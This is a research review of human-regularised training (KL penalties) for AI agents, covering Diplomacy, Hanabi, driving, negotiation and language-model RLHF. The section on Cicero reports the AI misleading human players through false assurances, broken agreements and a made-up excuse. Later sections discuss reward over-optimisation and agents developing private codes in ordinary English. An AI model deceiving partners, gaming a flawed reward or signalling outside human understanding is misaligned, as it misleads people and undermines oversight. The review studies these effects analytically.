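However, games among copies are a poor test of whether messages help Cicero play with people. All seven copies predict each other with the same networks, so they may coordinate well enough without talking. Having a silent Cicero play with people would have been a more direct test, but this experiment didn't include that.

The games with people provide better evidence. Before each negotiation, players recorded the moves they planned to make, so the researchers could see when a message changed their plans. Suggestions from one person to another succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people, even though Cicero made suggestions at about the same rate per message. By the end of a game, players were quite good at identifying Cicero, with an average F-score of 0.81 (this combines the share of Cicero players they caught with the share of their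 accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect).

Some of the gap in persuasion may be due to how people treat a known bot rather than to what the bot wrote. Players labelled 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, roughly 5% of those they sent it, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, roughly 2%. Brown and colleagues had hidden Cicero's identity in the league partly because they expected this kind of bias. The findings are compatible with the league results. Cicero's tactics were excellent and its conversation was good enough to pass as human in fast games, but it was worse than people at getting others to change their plans.

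### Whether Cicero deceived its partners

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, disputes this, citing transcripts from Cicero's games. The survey defines deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

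In the survey's main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was relying on this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

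Cicero's design accounts for much of this. It bases each message on its current plan, but it replans after every message and doesn't represent promises as commitments. The researchers acknowledge that it reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn. A promise can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it and contradict the plan a few minutes later, which would explain the demilitarised zone.

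The North Sea case is harder to explain in this way, because the plan with Germany came first. Two of Cicero's message filters may have contributed. The filter for contradictory messages missed about a third of them in testing, and the filter for strategic value removes messages that would harm Cicero's plan, such as a frank warning to an intended victim. The researchers also noticed that the dialogue model had trouble with hostile intentions, since people seldom warn the player they are about to attack. A model that imitates such people, with its most candid messages filtered out, could easily produce misleading reassurance without any part of the system selecting messages because they are false.

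The girlfriend message has no obvious strategic source. Anchoring an agent to human behaviour preserves people's excuses as well as their conventions, and this message looks like imitation, since a person who had disappeared for ten minutes might well say something similar.

We know from the transcripts that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured part of this by counting messages that committed the sender to a move the sender then didn't make. These made up 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments their detector flagged were real, and it couldn't detect false promises of alliance. Players nonetheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

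So the two claims differ little on the facts. Cicero probably broke specific commitments less often than people did, but it also misled people in ways that "largely honest" doesn't suggest. The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* criticises the *Science* paper for not mentioning any misbehaviour. The paper does say Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, but treats these as errors. Zijlstra says Cicero generally didn't lie about its moves and that the reason was strategic.

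In a response quoted by FinTech Weekly, a Meta spokesperson called Cicero "purely a research project" whose models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", and said the company had no plans to use the research.

### Diplomacy with newer language models

Later agents start from general language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes such a model to choose moves. Because there are enormously many possible sets of orders, the model breaks each set into a sequence of smaller choices and learns to approximate an equilibrium policy. Its developers report that it surpasses Cicero with 1.5% of Cicero's training data. DipLLM's data came from other models that used equilibrium search, so it may include knowledge those models gained in training. Beating Cicero is evidence of strength, but DORA's history in Diplomacy is a reason not to infer that people could work with DipLLM.

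*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including messages, without the specialised training that Cicero needed. It cites Wongkamjan and colleagues' result as a sign that special training in communication may matter less than people had thought. That inference is open to doubt, because Cicero was much less persuasive than its human opponents and the test of its messages used only copies of Cicero.

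Researchers have begun to compare how models and people negotiate, as well as who wins. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to sort messages by tactic, such as proposing a move or reassuring another player about their position, and relates the tactics to success in the game. This kind of comparison could show whether an agent that wins more still negotiates in ways that people recognise, much as top-1 accuracy does for moves.

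## Human-regularised training in Hanabi and simulated driving

BRBot, which trained only to respond to a model that imitates human players, finished sixth in the Diplomacy tournament, not far behind Diplodocus. This kind of training is the main alternative to the penalty, and a Hanabi study has tested both with the same human partners.

### Best response to an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues used the method in 2019 for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. They freeze an imitation policy, use it as the partner, and train a new agent by reinforcement learning to score as high as possible with it. Because the partner never changes, the agent can treat it as part of the game, which makes the problem ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. In the game with actions X, Y and Z, such an agent would move from X to Y and stop there, since its partner would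 keep picking X. If the policy imitated people perfectly, this training would produce the best possible partner for them.

In practice, models trained to imitate people play worse than the people they copy, so an agent trained with them never learns to work with a good partner. They have also never seen the moves that people don't make, so they respond to those moves more or less arbitrarily. Over millions of games, reinforcement learning will find odd moves that happen to make the imitation model play a little better. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that such moves confuse people, who may stop playing normally or give up on a partner that makes no sense.

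They trained a best response of this kind in Hanabi. It averaged 23.19 points with an imitation policy that averages only 19.72 with a copy of itself. They took the gap as a hint of overfitting, though a strong player can also raise a weak partner's score without overfitting.

### piKL3

Hu and colleagues' own method, piKL3, keeps the idea of a best response but adds the piKL penalty at three points.

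The first is the stand-in for people. Jacob and colleagues had shown that piKL search can predict human Hanabi moves about as well as an imitation policy while making far fewer blunders. Hu and colleagues used this search to generate 250,000 games, anchoring both players to an imitation policy trained on the Board Game Arena games. Each player drew its own λ, from a range around 1, 2, 5 or 10. A new network then learned to imitate these games, with the centre of the range as an extra input. Setting that input to 10 produces fairly typical human play, and setting it to 1 produces stronger play that still resembles it. With its own copy, the network averaged 21.81 at the first setting and 22.66 at the second. The researchers could have repeated the procedure, with the improved network in the simulations and the same anchor, but one round was enough. (It was an expensive round, occupying 500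 GPUs for 42 hours.)

The second step trains a best response to this network, with a skill setting that changes from game to game. The training method is Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total score to expect after action a in situation s. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward r plus the value of the best next action. Hu and colleagues changed which next action counts:

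Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′) + λ · log τ(a′ | s′)

Here s′ is the agent's next situation, γ is the discount and τ is the imitation policy. Cicero chooses its final move by the same rule. Suppose one hint leads to an expected 20.3 further points and another to 20.0, but people give the first hint one time in a thousand and the second 40% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning chooses the first. With λ at 0.1, the value Hu and colleagues used, the first hint totals 20.3 − 0.69 = 19.61 and the second 20.0 − 0.09 = 19.91, so the agent chooses the second. The rarer hint would have to earn about 0.6 points more than the common one to be chosen. The update uses the unpenalised 20.0, so Q still estimates the score and the penalty affects only the choice of action.

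When playing with people, this agent will still face situations that never came up in training, where a network's choice can be terrible. The third step therefore adds search during play. The agent runs 5,000 simulations per move and applies piKL's formula with λ set to 2, but uses its own trained policy as the anchor. At that setting, the search overrides a strong preference of the policy only for a gain of several points. In Hanabi, a gain that large nearly always comes from avoiding a third mistake, which a short simulation is enough to predict.

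### piKL3 with people

For the first trial, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through board game forums, social media and Hanabi groups. Each tester played three games in random order, one with piKL3, one with the unpenalised best response and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. False usernames and artificial delays hid which partners were programs. A game scored zero if the players made a third mistake.

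| Testers | With a human expert | With the best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| 2 newcomers | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The trial can't distinguish the two programs, whose averages differ by less than half a point. Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperformed the human experts, but that is shakier than it sounds. The gap is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if you treat the games as independent. (Every tester met all three kinds of partner, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but the researchers don't give one.)

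Pairs of experts who had never met averaged 23.14 points, because the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. The same experts did badly with beginners, who don't know those conventions. The programs had learned from games on Board Game Arena, where few experts play. They scored about four to six points more than the human experts did when paired with beginners and intermediate players, but about four to six points less when paired with expert testers. So how an agent compares with a human partner may depend on whose games it learned from.

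In the second trial, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two programs, and knew which one they were playing with. The researchers paid them 60 cents a point.

| | Best response (111 games) | piKL3 (113 games) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 | 0.058 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two programs were equally good. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and both match one-sided tests, which count only differences in piKL3's favour. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.12. Hu and colleagues call the results "strongly suggestive", which seems generous, though a point matters more near the top of the scale, where improvement is hardest.

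Even if the gain is real, its source is unclear. piKL3 differs from the agent it was compared with in having a better model of human play, a penalty during training and a search during play, and the budget was too small to test these separately. The plain best response also played fairly well with people, so overfitting to the imitation model did only modest harm in this game, where that model was trained on a very large dataset.

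### Human proxies for Hanabi

Trials like these are expensive and hard to repeat, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, tests agents with human proxies trained on games from the hanab.live community. Two-player games in that community average 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 on Board Game Arena. To stop developers from training against the proxies, the researchers provide access only through a web service that limits each entrant to 1,000 games for each number of players.

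The researchers first trained policies to imitate human play, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. With three players, copies of an imitation policy playing together scored zero in about 71% of games, while the proxies produced by the self-play stage did so in 0.27%. The two-player proxies still matched 63% of human moves, compared with 67% for the imitation policies.

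The training objective weighs the two aims as

(1 − λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · KL(τ‖π)

where τ is the imitation policy and π is the agent. This λ runs from 0 to 1 and balances two training losses, so its values aren't comparable with piKL's, which are in points.

The divergence is also the reverse of piKL's KL(π‖τ). Suppose people give each of two hints half the time and never give a third.

| What the agent does | piKL's KL(π‖τ) | The challenge's KL(τ‖π) |
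|---|---|---|
| Gives each human hint 45% of the time and the third hint 10% | infinite | 0.11 |
| Always gives the first hint | 0.69 | infinite |

piKL's version forbids moves that people never make but tolerates an agent that drops some of their habits. The challenge's version does the reverse, so the agent has to keep every human habit alive at some level, and it can try a new move fairly cheaply. (A neural network rarely gives a move a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "infinite" means very large.) If an imitation policy has learned a rare signal, the challenge's version gives the agent a stronger reason not to lose it. On the other hand, it is a weaker barrier against adding a private code.

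A practical reason to prefer this direction is that, apart from a constant, KL(τ‖π) equals −Σ τ(a) · log π(a), the behavioural cloning loss with the imitation policy as the teacher instead of recorded moves. Training can therefore continue cloning in every situation the agent reaches, including those that appear in no human game.

### What happened without the penalty

The researchers also tested the penalty by varying only λ. They trained a new two-player imitation policy, which averaged 19.53 when paired with a copy of itself. Eight agents started from this policy and each trained by self-play for 20 billion steps.

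| λ | Human moves ranked first | Perfect games with its copy (of 5,000) | Zero scores with its copy (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no self-play | 67.4% | – | – |
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

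All eight agents averaged well above 19.53 with their own copies, and the best, with λ at 0.13, reached 23.42. Most also averaged above 19.53 when paired with the imitation policy they had started from, but the agents with λ at 0 and 0.01 fell well below it. The agent with λ at 0, which trained without the penalty, played competently with its copy and never scored less than 13 in 5,000 games. After 20 billion training steps, however, it could no longer play well with the imitation policy.

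This is cleaner evidence of drift than anything from Diplomacy. All eight agents started the same way and were trained the same way apart from λ, and when two competent players score badly in Hanabi, the cause has to be how they play together. Agreement with people fell from 67.4% to 32.7%. The average loss on human moves rose from 0.47 to 7.39, so the agent typically assigned a probability of less than one in a thousand to the move a person made.

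It is less clear how the unpenalised agent drifted. In the two-action game, self-play that starts close to a human convention stays there. Here it didn't, possibly because the value function started from scratch, so the first updates followed nearly random estimates of which moves were good. Every agent's divergence from the imitation policy jumped in the first few updates. In another test, with the proxies' own training settings and no penalty, agents quickly lost much of their ability to play even with copies of themselves and recovered only slowly. The unpenalised agent may therefore have first forgotten the human conventions and then developed others, rather than being drawn away gradually by reward. A better-trained value function might have reduced this forgetting, but the researchers didn't try one.

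That other test also included three-player games. When an imitation policy played with human proxies instead of its own copies, its average score rose from 7.19 to 18.92. The unpenalised agent's rose only from 3.99 to 6.93, but its low score with its own copies shows that it had lost general playing ability as well as its conventions.

A small penalty only delays drift. With the weaker penalties, divergence from the imitation policy was still growing during training, while with the stronger ones it shrank after the initial jump. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.20 nearly doubled agreement with people and produced almost 13 times as many perfect games. Human conventions were evidently better than any the unpenalised agent found. The agents began to pick up the imitation policy's blunders along with its habits only when λ exceeded 0.20.

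The partners in this test were all programs. The researchers list games between the proxies and people as future work.

### Which methods play well with the proxies

The challenge's first leaderboard compares methods with and without human data. Entrants may use only a small public set of games, with about 1,000 for training and some more for validation at each player count. The table gives each method's average score when playing with the proxies.

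| Method | Human games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to an imitation policy | public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with the penalty | public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play alone | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 | 14.62 |
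| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation policy alone | public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |

In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning, which reasons from the literal meaning of hints, beat every method that used the public games. The penalty did poorly, though it raised the score from the imitation policy's 2.12 to 12.76. The imitation policy, trained on only 1,000 games, matched just 46% of human moves, so the penalty kept the agent close to a poor model of human play. Training an imitation policy good enough for this purpose evidently takes far more games.

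With the full dataset, the best response scored 22.59, about what the proxies score with each other (22.76). This doesn't settle how well it would play with people, because it and the proxies learned from the same games and may share the same errors. Although it had learned to respond to human-like play, its own moves were not very human. Its loss in predicting human moves was 5.00, against 0.54 for the proxies.

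DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in January 2025, played without any training for Hanabi. In two-player games, adding a summary of the community's conventions to its instructions nearly doubled its average score, but its median score was zero with or without the summary. It played only 100 games. The printed three-player instructions also mistakenly give the team three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, which may have hurt its play. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* covers 17 language models in games with two to five players. With instructions that stated what could be deduced about each card, the strongest averaged more than 15 points, still behind experienced people and purpose-built agents. Newer models may well do better.

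### Driving with a pinch of human data

As in Hanabi, everyone on the road does better by following the same conventions, but each driver also has their own destination. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Developers can forbid such habits one at a time, as in GIGAFLOW, a 2025 self-play system that needed nine separately tuned reward terms. Alternatively, they can penalise the agent for departing from human play, as in Diplomacy and Hanabi.

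*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 study by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, which found that the penalty made simulated drivers more human-like and better at coordinating with recorded traffic. The earlier study's simulator was slow, so five days of training covered only 140 million steps in 200 traffic scenes. The new study ran 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

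The researchers trained imitation policies on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. They then trained driving agents by self-play, starting from random parameters. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The penalty was KL(τ‖π), as in the Hanabi challenge, with a weight of 0.075.

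In the main test, one agent drove in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes while all other road users followed their recorded paths. SMART is a program that learns mainly by imitation.

| Driver | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% ± 0.5 | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% ± 0.4 | 1.4% | 94.1% |
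| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% ± 0.3 | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% ± 0.3 | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

An anchor trained on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data barely helped. The overall success rate hardly changed, though, because the penalised agents left the road more often. The anchor reached its goal cleanly in only 37% of scenes, so the agent learned to drive competently from self-play, and the anchor mainly influenced which competent way of driving it learned. In Hanabi, by contrast, an anchor trained on 1,000 games was too weak, probably because a driver can learn more of what it needs from the simulator and the reward than a Hanabi player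 can.

The 30-minute figure also understates the human input, because the roads, starting positions and destinations in the self-play scenes came from up to 50,000 recordings, or about 125 hours of traffic. With only 10 scenes, even the penalised agent caused collisions 14% of the time.

The penalty kept the agent close to the imitation policy, whereas without it the divergence grew steadily throughout training. The unpenalised agent was on average 14.1 metres from the human driver's position at the same moment, compared with 5.9 metres for the penalised agent. Most of the unpenalised agent's distance was along the direction of travel, because it was speeding. It finished scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, against 6.4 for the penalised agent. Future reward is discounted, so arriving early gives a slightly higher return, and nothing in the reward favours a normal pace. Much of the gap therefore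 comes from an incomplete reward rather than from conflicting conventions. The growing divergence also isn't evidence that training erases human habits, because these agents started from random parameters and had none.

Cornelisse and colleagues report that the penalty also made collisions milder. The worst one changed the car's speed by 14.8 metres per second without the penalty and 7.4 with it. They report that the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour was 23.3% without the penalty and 2.0% with it. The 23.3% is too high to fit the average they report for the same agent, so the two figures may cover different sets of collisions.

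Unlike real drivers, recorded cars never react to the agent and can drive into it from behind, so the researchers count at-fault collisions separately. Training among recorded traffic is the driving equivalent of training a best response to fixed partners. It reduced at-fault collisions in that traffic to 0.2–0.3%, lower than any self-play agent's rate. Among their own copies, these agents did worse than self-play agents, with rates of 0.8–1.2%.

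In the 200 scenes where the agent's path crossed other paths most often, agents trained with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for SMART with 52 days of data. The penalised agents' advantage over SMART in at-fault collisions almost disappeared in these scenes, which demand the most coordination, though SMART reached its destination cleanly far less often.

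## Language models: drift away from human language and the same penalty

A language model starts out as an imitation policy, because pretraining is behavioural cloning with words in place of moves: the model learns to predict the next word of text that people have written. Most developers then train the model further with rewards. Cicero's dialogue model was not trained with rewards, so it gives no evidence of how they affect a model's language. Researchers who did use rewards often saw the language drift, and many of them used the same penalty as piKL to limit it.

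### Negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents to bargain in English. Two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a model to imitate them. They then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning in simulated conversations.

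When the researchers updated both agents in a conversation, the agents' language diverged from human language. They report this as an observation, in one sentence without figures. To limit the divergence, they kept the partner fixed as the imitation model and made one supervised update on human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The supervised update serves the same purpose as the imitation term in observationally augmented self-play.

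With both precautions, the drift was small. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts a person's next word. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on conversations held out of training. Lewis and colleagues note that even this rise may come from different decisions about what to say rather than worse English.

The table gives average scores, counting a failure to agree as zero.

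| Agent | With the imitation model | With people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, with search over simulated conversations | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the imitation model but did not raise it against people. The agents that pursued reward tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. The imitation model often gave in, but people sometimes walked away, even though that earned them nothing. So an agent can keep using ordinary English and still develop bargaining habits that some people won't accept.

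### A private code in ordinary English

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) measured the drift in more detail. A speaker sees two pictures and describes one, and a listener has to pick the right picture from the description. Both earn 1 if the listener is right and −1 if not. The pictures are simple scenes with characters called Mike and Jenny, and people had written several captions for each picture.

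The researchers trained several kinds of speaker, each with its own listener, then collected 400 choices from human listeners for each speaker. The results below are for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would be right half the time. The last column is the log probability that a separate language model gave the speaker's messages, so a very negative number means unnatural English.

| Speaker | Right with its own listener | Right with people | Log probability of messages |
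|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human text | 98% | 50% | – |
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Captioning model, then reward | 82% | 62% | −442 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Frozen captioning model, with a reward-trained chooser | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

The speaker trained on reward alone communicated almost perfectly with its own listener but was useless to people. Training on reward also damaged the captioning model's English, and it produced messages such as "it is camping camping" with the last word repeated many times. The KL penalty, which kept the speaker close to the original captioning model, prevented most of this.

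Yet the penalised speaker still did worse with people than the captioning model trained without reward. This may be partly because the speaker wasn't given the second picture, so it could learn little from reward about telling the two apart. The best speaker kept the captioning model unchanged, drew 20 captions from it, and used reward only to train a second network, which was given both pictures, to choose among them. HumanDNVI-NPU's fixed human proposals in Diplomacy worked in a similar way.

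Lazaridou and colleagues then tested whether a private code can form when every message is fluent, accurate English. The speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When only the network that chose the caption learned, the trained listener was right 88% of the time and people 92%. When the parts of both agents that process the pictures could also learn, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

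In one case the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The two agents had settled on a meaning beyond the words, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow. The researchers call this *pragmatic drift*, and it is a convention like the Hanabi agents' private hints.

A KL penalty on the speaker does little to discourage such a code. If five captions are equally likely under the anchor, always sending the same one gives a divergence of log 5, about 1.6, whatever the listener takes it to mean. The penalty depends on how likely people are to write the words, so a familiar sentence with a new meaning receives only a small penalty.

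Training with a fixed listener, which can't adapt to the speaker, is a more direct remedy. It raised the penalised speaker's score with people from 69% to 75%, but one of the other speakers fell from 71% to 68%.

### The same formula, as a Bayesian update

Developers usually apply the penalty to large language models during *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of texts, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. The objective is commonly this score minus β times the KL divergence of the language model from its version before this training.

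Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse why the KL penalty works. Without it, the best policy for a given prompt is to write the highest-scoring text every time. They call this *distribution collapse*. It would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody would want a model that always gave the same response to a prompt. In earlier experiments on translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks, maximising reward had made models less fluent and more repetitive.

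With the penalty, piKL's formula for a single choice gives the best policy. The action is a whole text, the anchor is the starting model, and β takes the place of λ.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior. Suppose the starting model gives reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20%, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the evidence multiplies B's odds by e², about 7.4, so its probability rises from 20% to 65%.

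The mathematics was not new, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes when restating the proof. Korbak and colleagues add the argument that the divergence accounts for the method's success. Maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while some methods that minimise a divergence but are not reinforcement learning work well.

That conclusion is about the optimum, though, and real training may stop well short of it. The researchers also concede that their account doesn't explain why, in experiments, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The reward model supplies the evidence for the Bayesian update, so if it is wrong, the formula moves the language model towards the wrong texts.

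### What the penalty did about a flawed reward

To measure that problem, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the "true" preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of texts, then trained a language model to score highly on one of the smaller models. They could therefore check the true score throughout training, which would be far too expensive with human judges.

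The score from the smaller model kept climbing, while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of 1 for a and 0.4 for b, the true score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back to its starting level at about 150. Later work that trains on preferences without a separate reward model has also found a rise followed by a fall, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

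Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the model being trained settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would have. The smaller model's score, however, was higher at each divergence with the penalty, so the gap between apparent and real quality was larger.

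The penalty therefore prevented the true score from collapsing only if its weight happened to stop the model near the peak. Developers can't locate the peak without a reliable measure of what people want, which they lack. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already discourages large steps away from the model's recent policy, and they don't know why that seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

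In Diplomacy, by contrast, the penalty produced a much better agent, which stopping early would not have done. This is probably because the penalty in self-play also shapes the partners, and so the experience the agent learns from. A fixed reward model doesn't change with the language model, so its errors are the same with or without a penalty.

KL divergence is also a poor gauge of how much a model has changed, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while a large one can be irrelevant to the reward. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with drawing n texts from the starting model and keeping the one the reward model rates highest. Picking the best of 1,000 gives a divergence of about 5.9, whereas reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence for a similar improvement.

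### Reasoning models and the shrinking penalty

A newer kind of training rewards the model only for its final answer. The model first writes a *reasoning trace*, the working before its answer, and then a program checks whether the answer is right. Because this training has no reward model to exploit, one reason for the penalty is weaker.

The best-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning because the developers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what it could discover. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

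DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO and kept the algorithm's KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001. But every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps, so the reference changed about 25 times. DeepSeek's original use of GRPO had measured divergence from a fixed starting model, as *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. With a moving reference, the penalty slows drift between updates but does not limit the total drift. Diplodocus kept its anchor fixed throughout training for this reason.

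Other recipes drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, removes it on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point and need not be restrained. This is a reason to train without the penalty, but it doesn't show that the drift is harmless. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to answer quickly and when to reason at length, also sets the penalty's weight to zero. The starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so penalising departures from it would discourage the behaviour the developers wanted.

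*APO* (2025) trained a model that handles images as well as text, with and without the penalty. The unpenalised model did better on visual mathematics problems at most stages of training, but the penalised model was consistently better on general benchmarks. The paper attributes this difference to forgetting, since the unpenalised model moves further from the reference and loses earlier knowledge. This is evidence that a penalty can preserve what a language model has learned, though the benchmarks test knowledge and skills, not whether the model writes like a person.

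Some developers keep the penalty to stabilise training rather than to preserve human language. In *Target Policy Optimization*'s experiments with models trained from scratch, GRPO's error rate rose during training without the penalty. The penalty in those experiments measured how far the model had moved from the version that wrote the current batch of answers. The models had no human behaviour to preserve, so the penalty only kept training stable. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still lists the penalty as part of training on checkable answers. Practice is mixed, and a paper that reports "a KL penalty" may be using it to keep the model close to human text or just to limit the size of each training step.

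### What happened to the reasoning text

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek reported this but did not measure it in that model, as *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) notes. DeepSeek did measure language consistency in a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, where it fell steadily during training.

DeepSeek began training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language stable, while results were similar in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The reward encourages only the use of the intended language, much as each separately tuned reward term for a driving agent forbids only a particular manoeuvre.

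DeepSeek also found that the frequency of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. The model's vocabulary changed, but the words seem to keep their ordinary meanings, and a person correcting their own working might well write "wait".

*Cross-lingual Collapse* tracked the language of reasoning across several languages as GRPO training progressed. The traces reverted from the language of the question to the one that dominated pretraining, and performance in languages with little training data fell badly. The model drifted from one human language to another.

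Researchers disagree about whether mixing languages is useful. If it made no difference to the answers, reward would leave the choice of language to chance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that English–Chinese mixing arose during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Forcing such models to reason in one language lowered their accuracy, and guiding them to switch at well-chosen points raised it. The reward may therefore have selected for some of the mixing.

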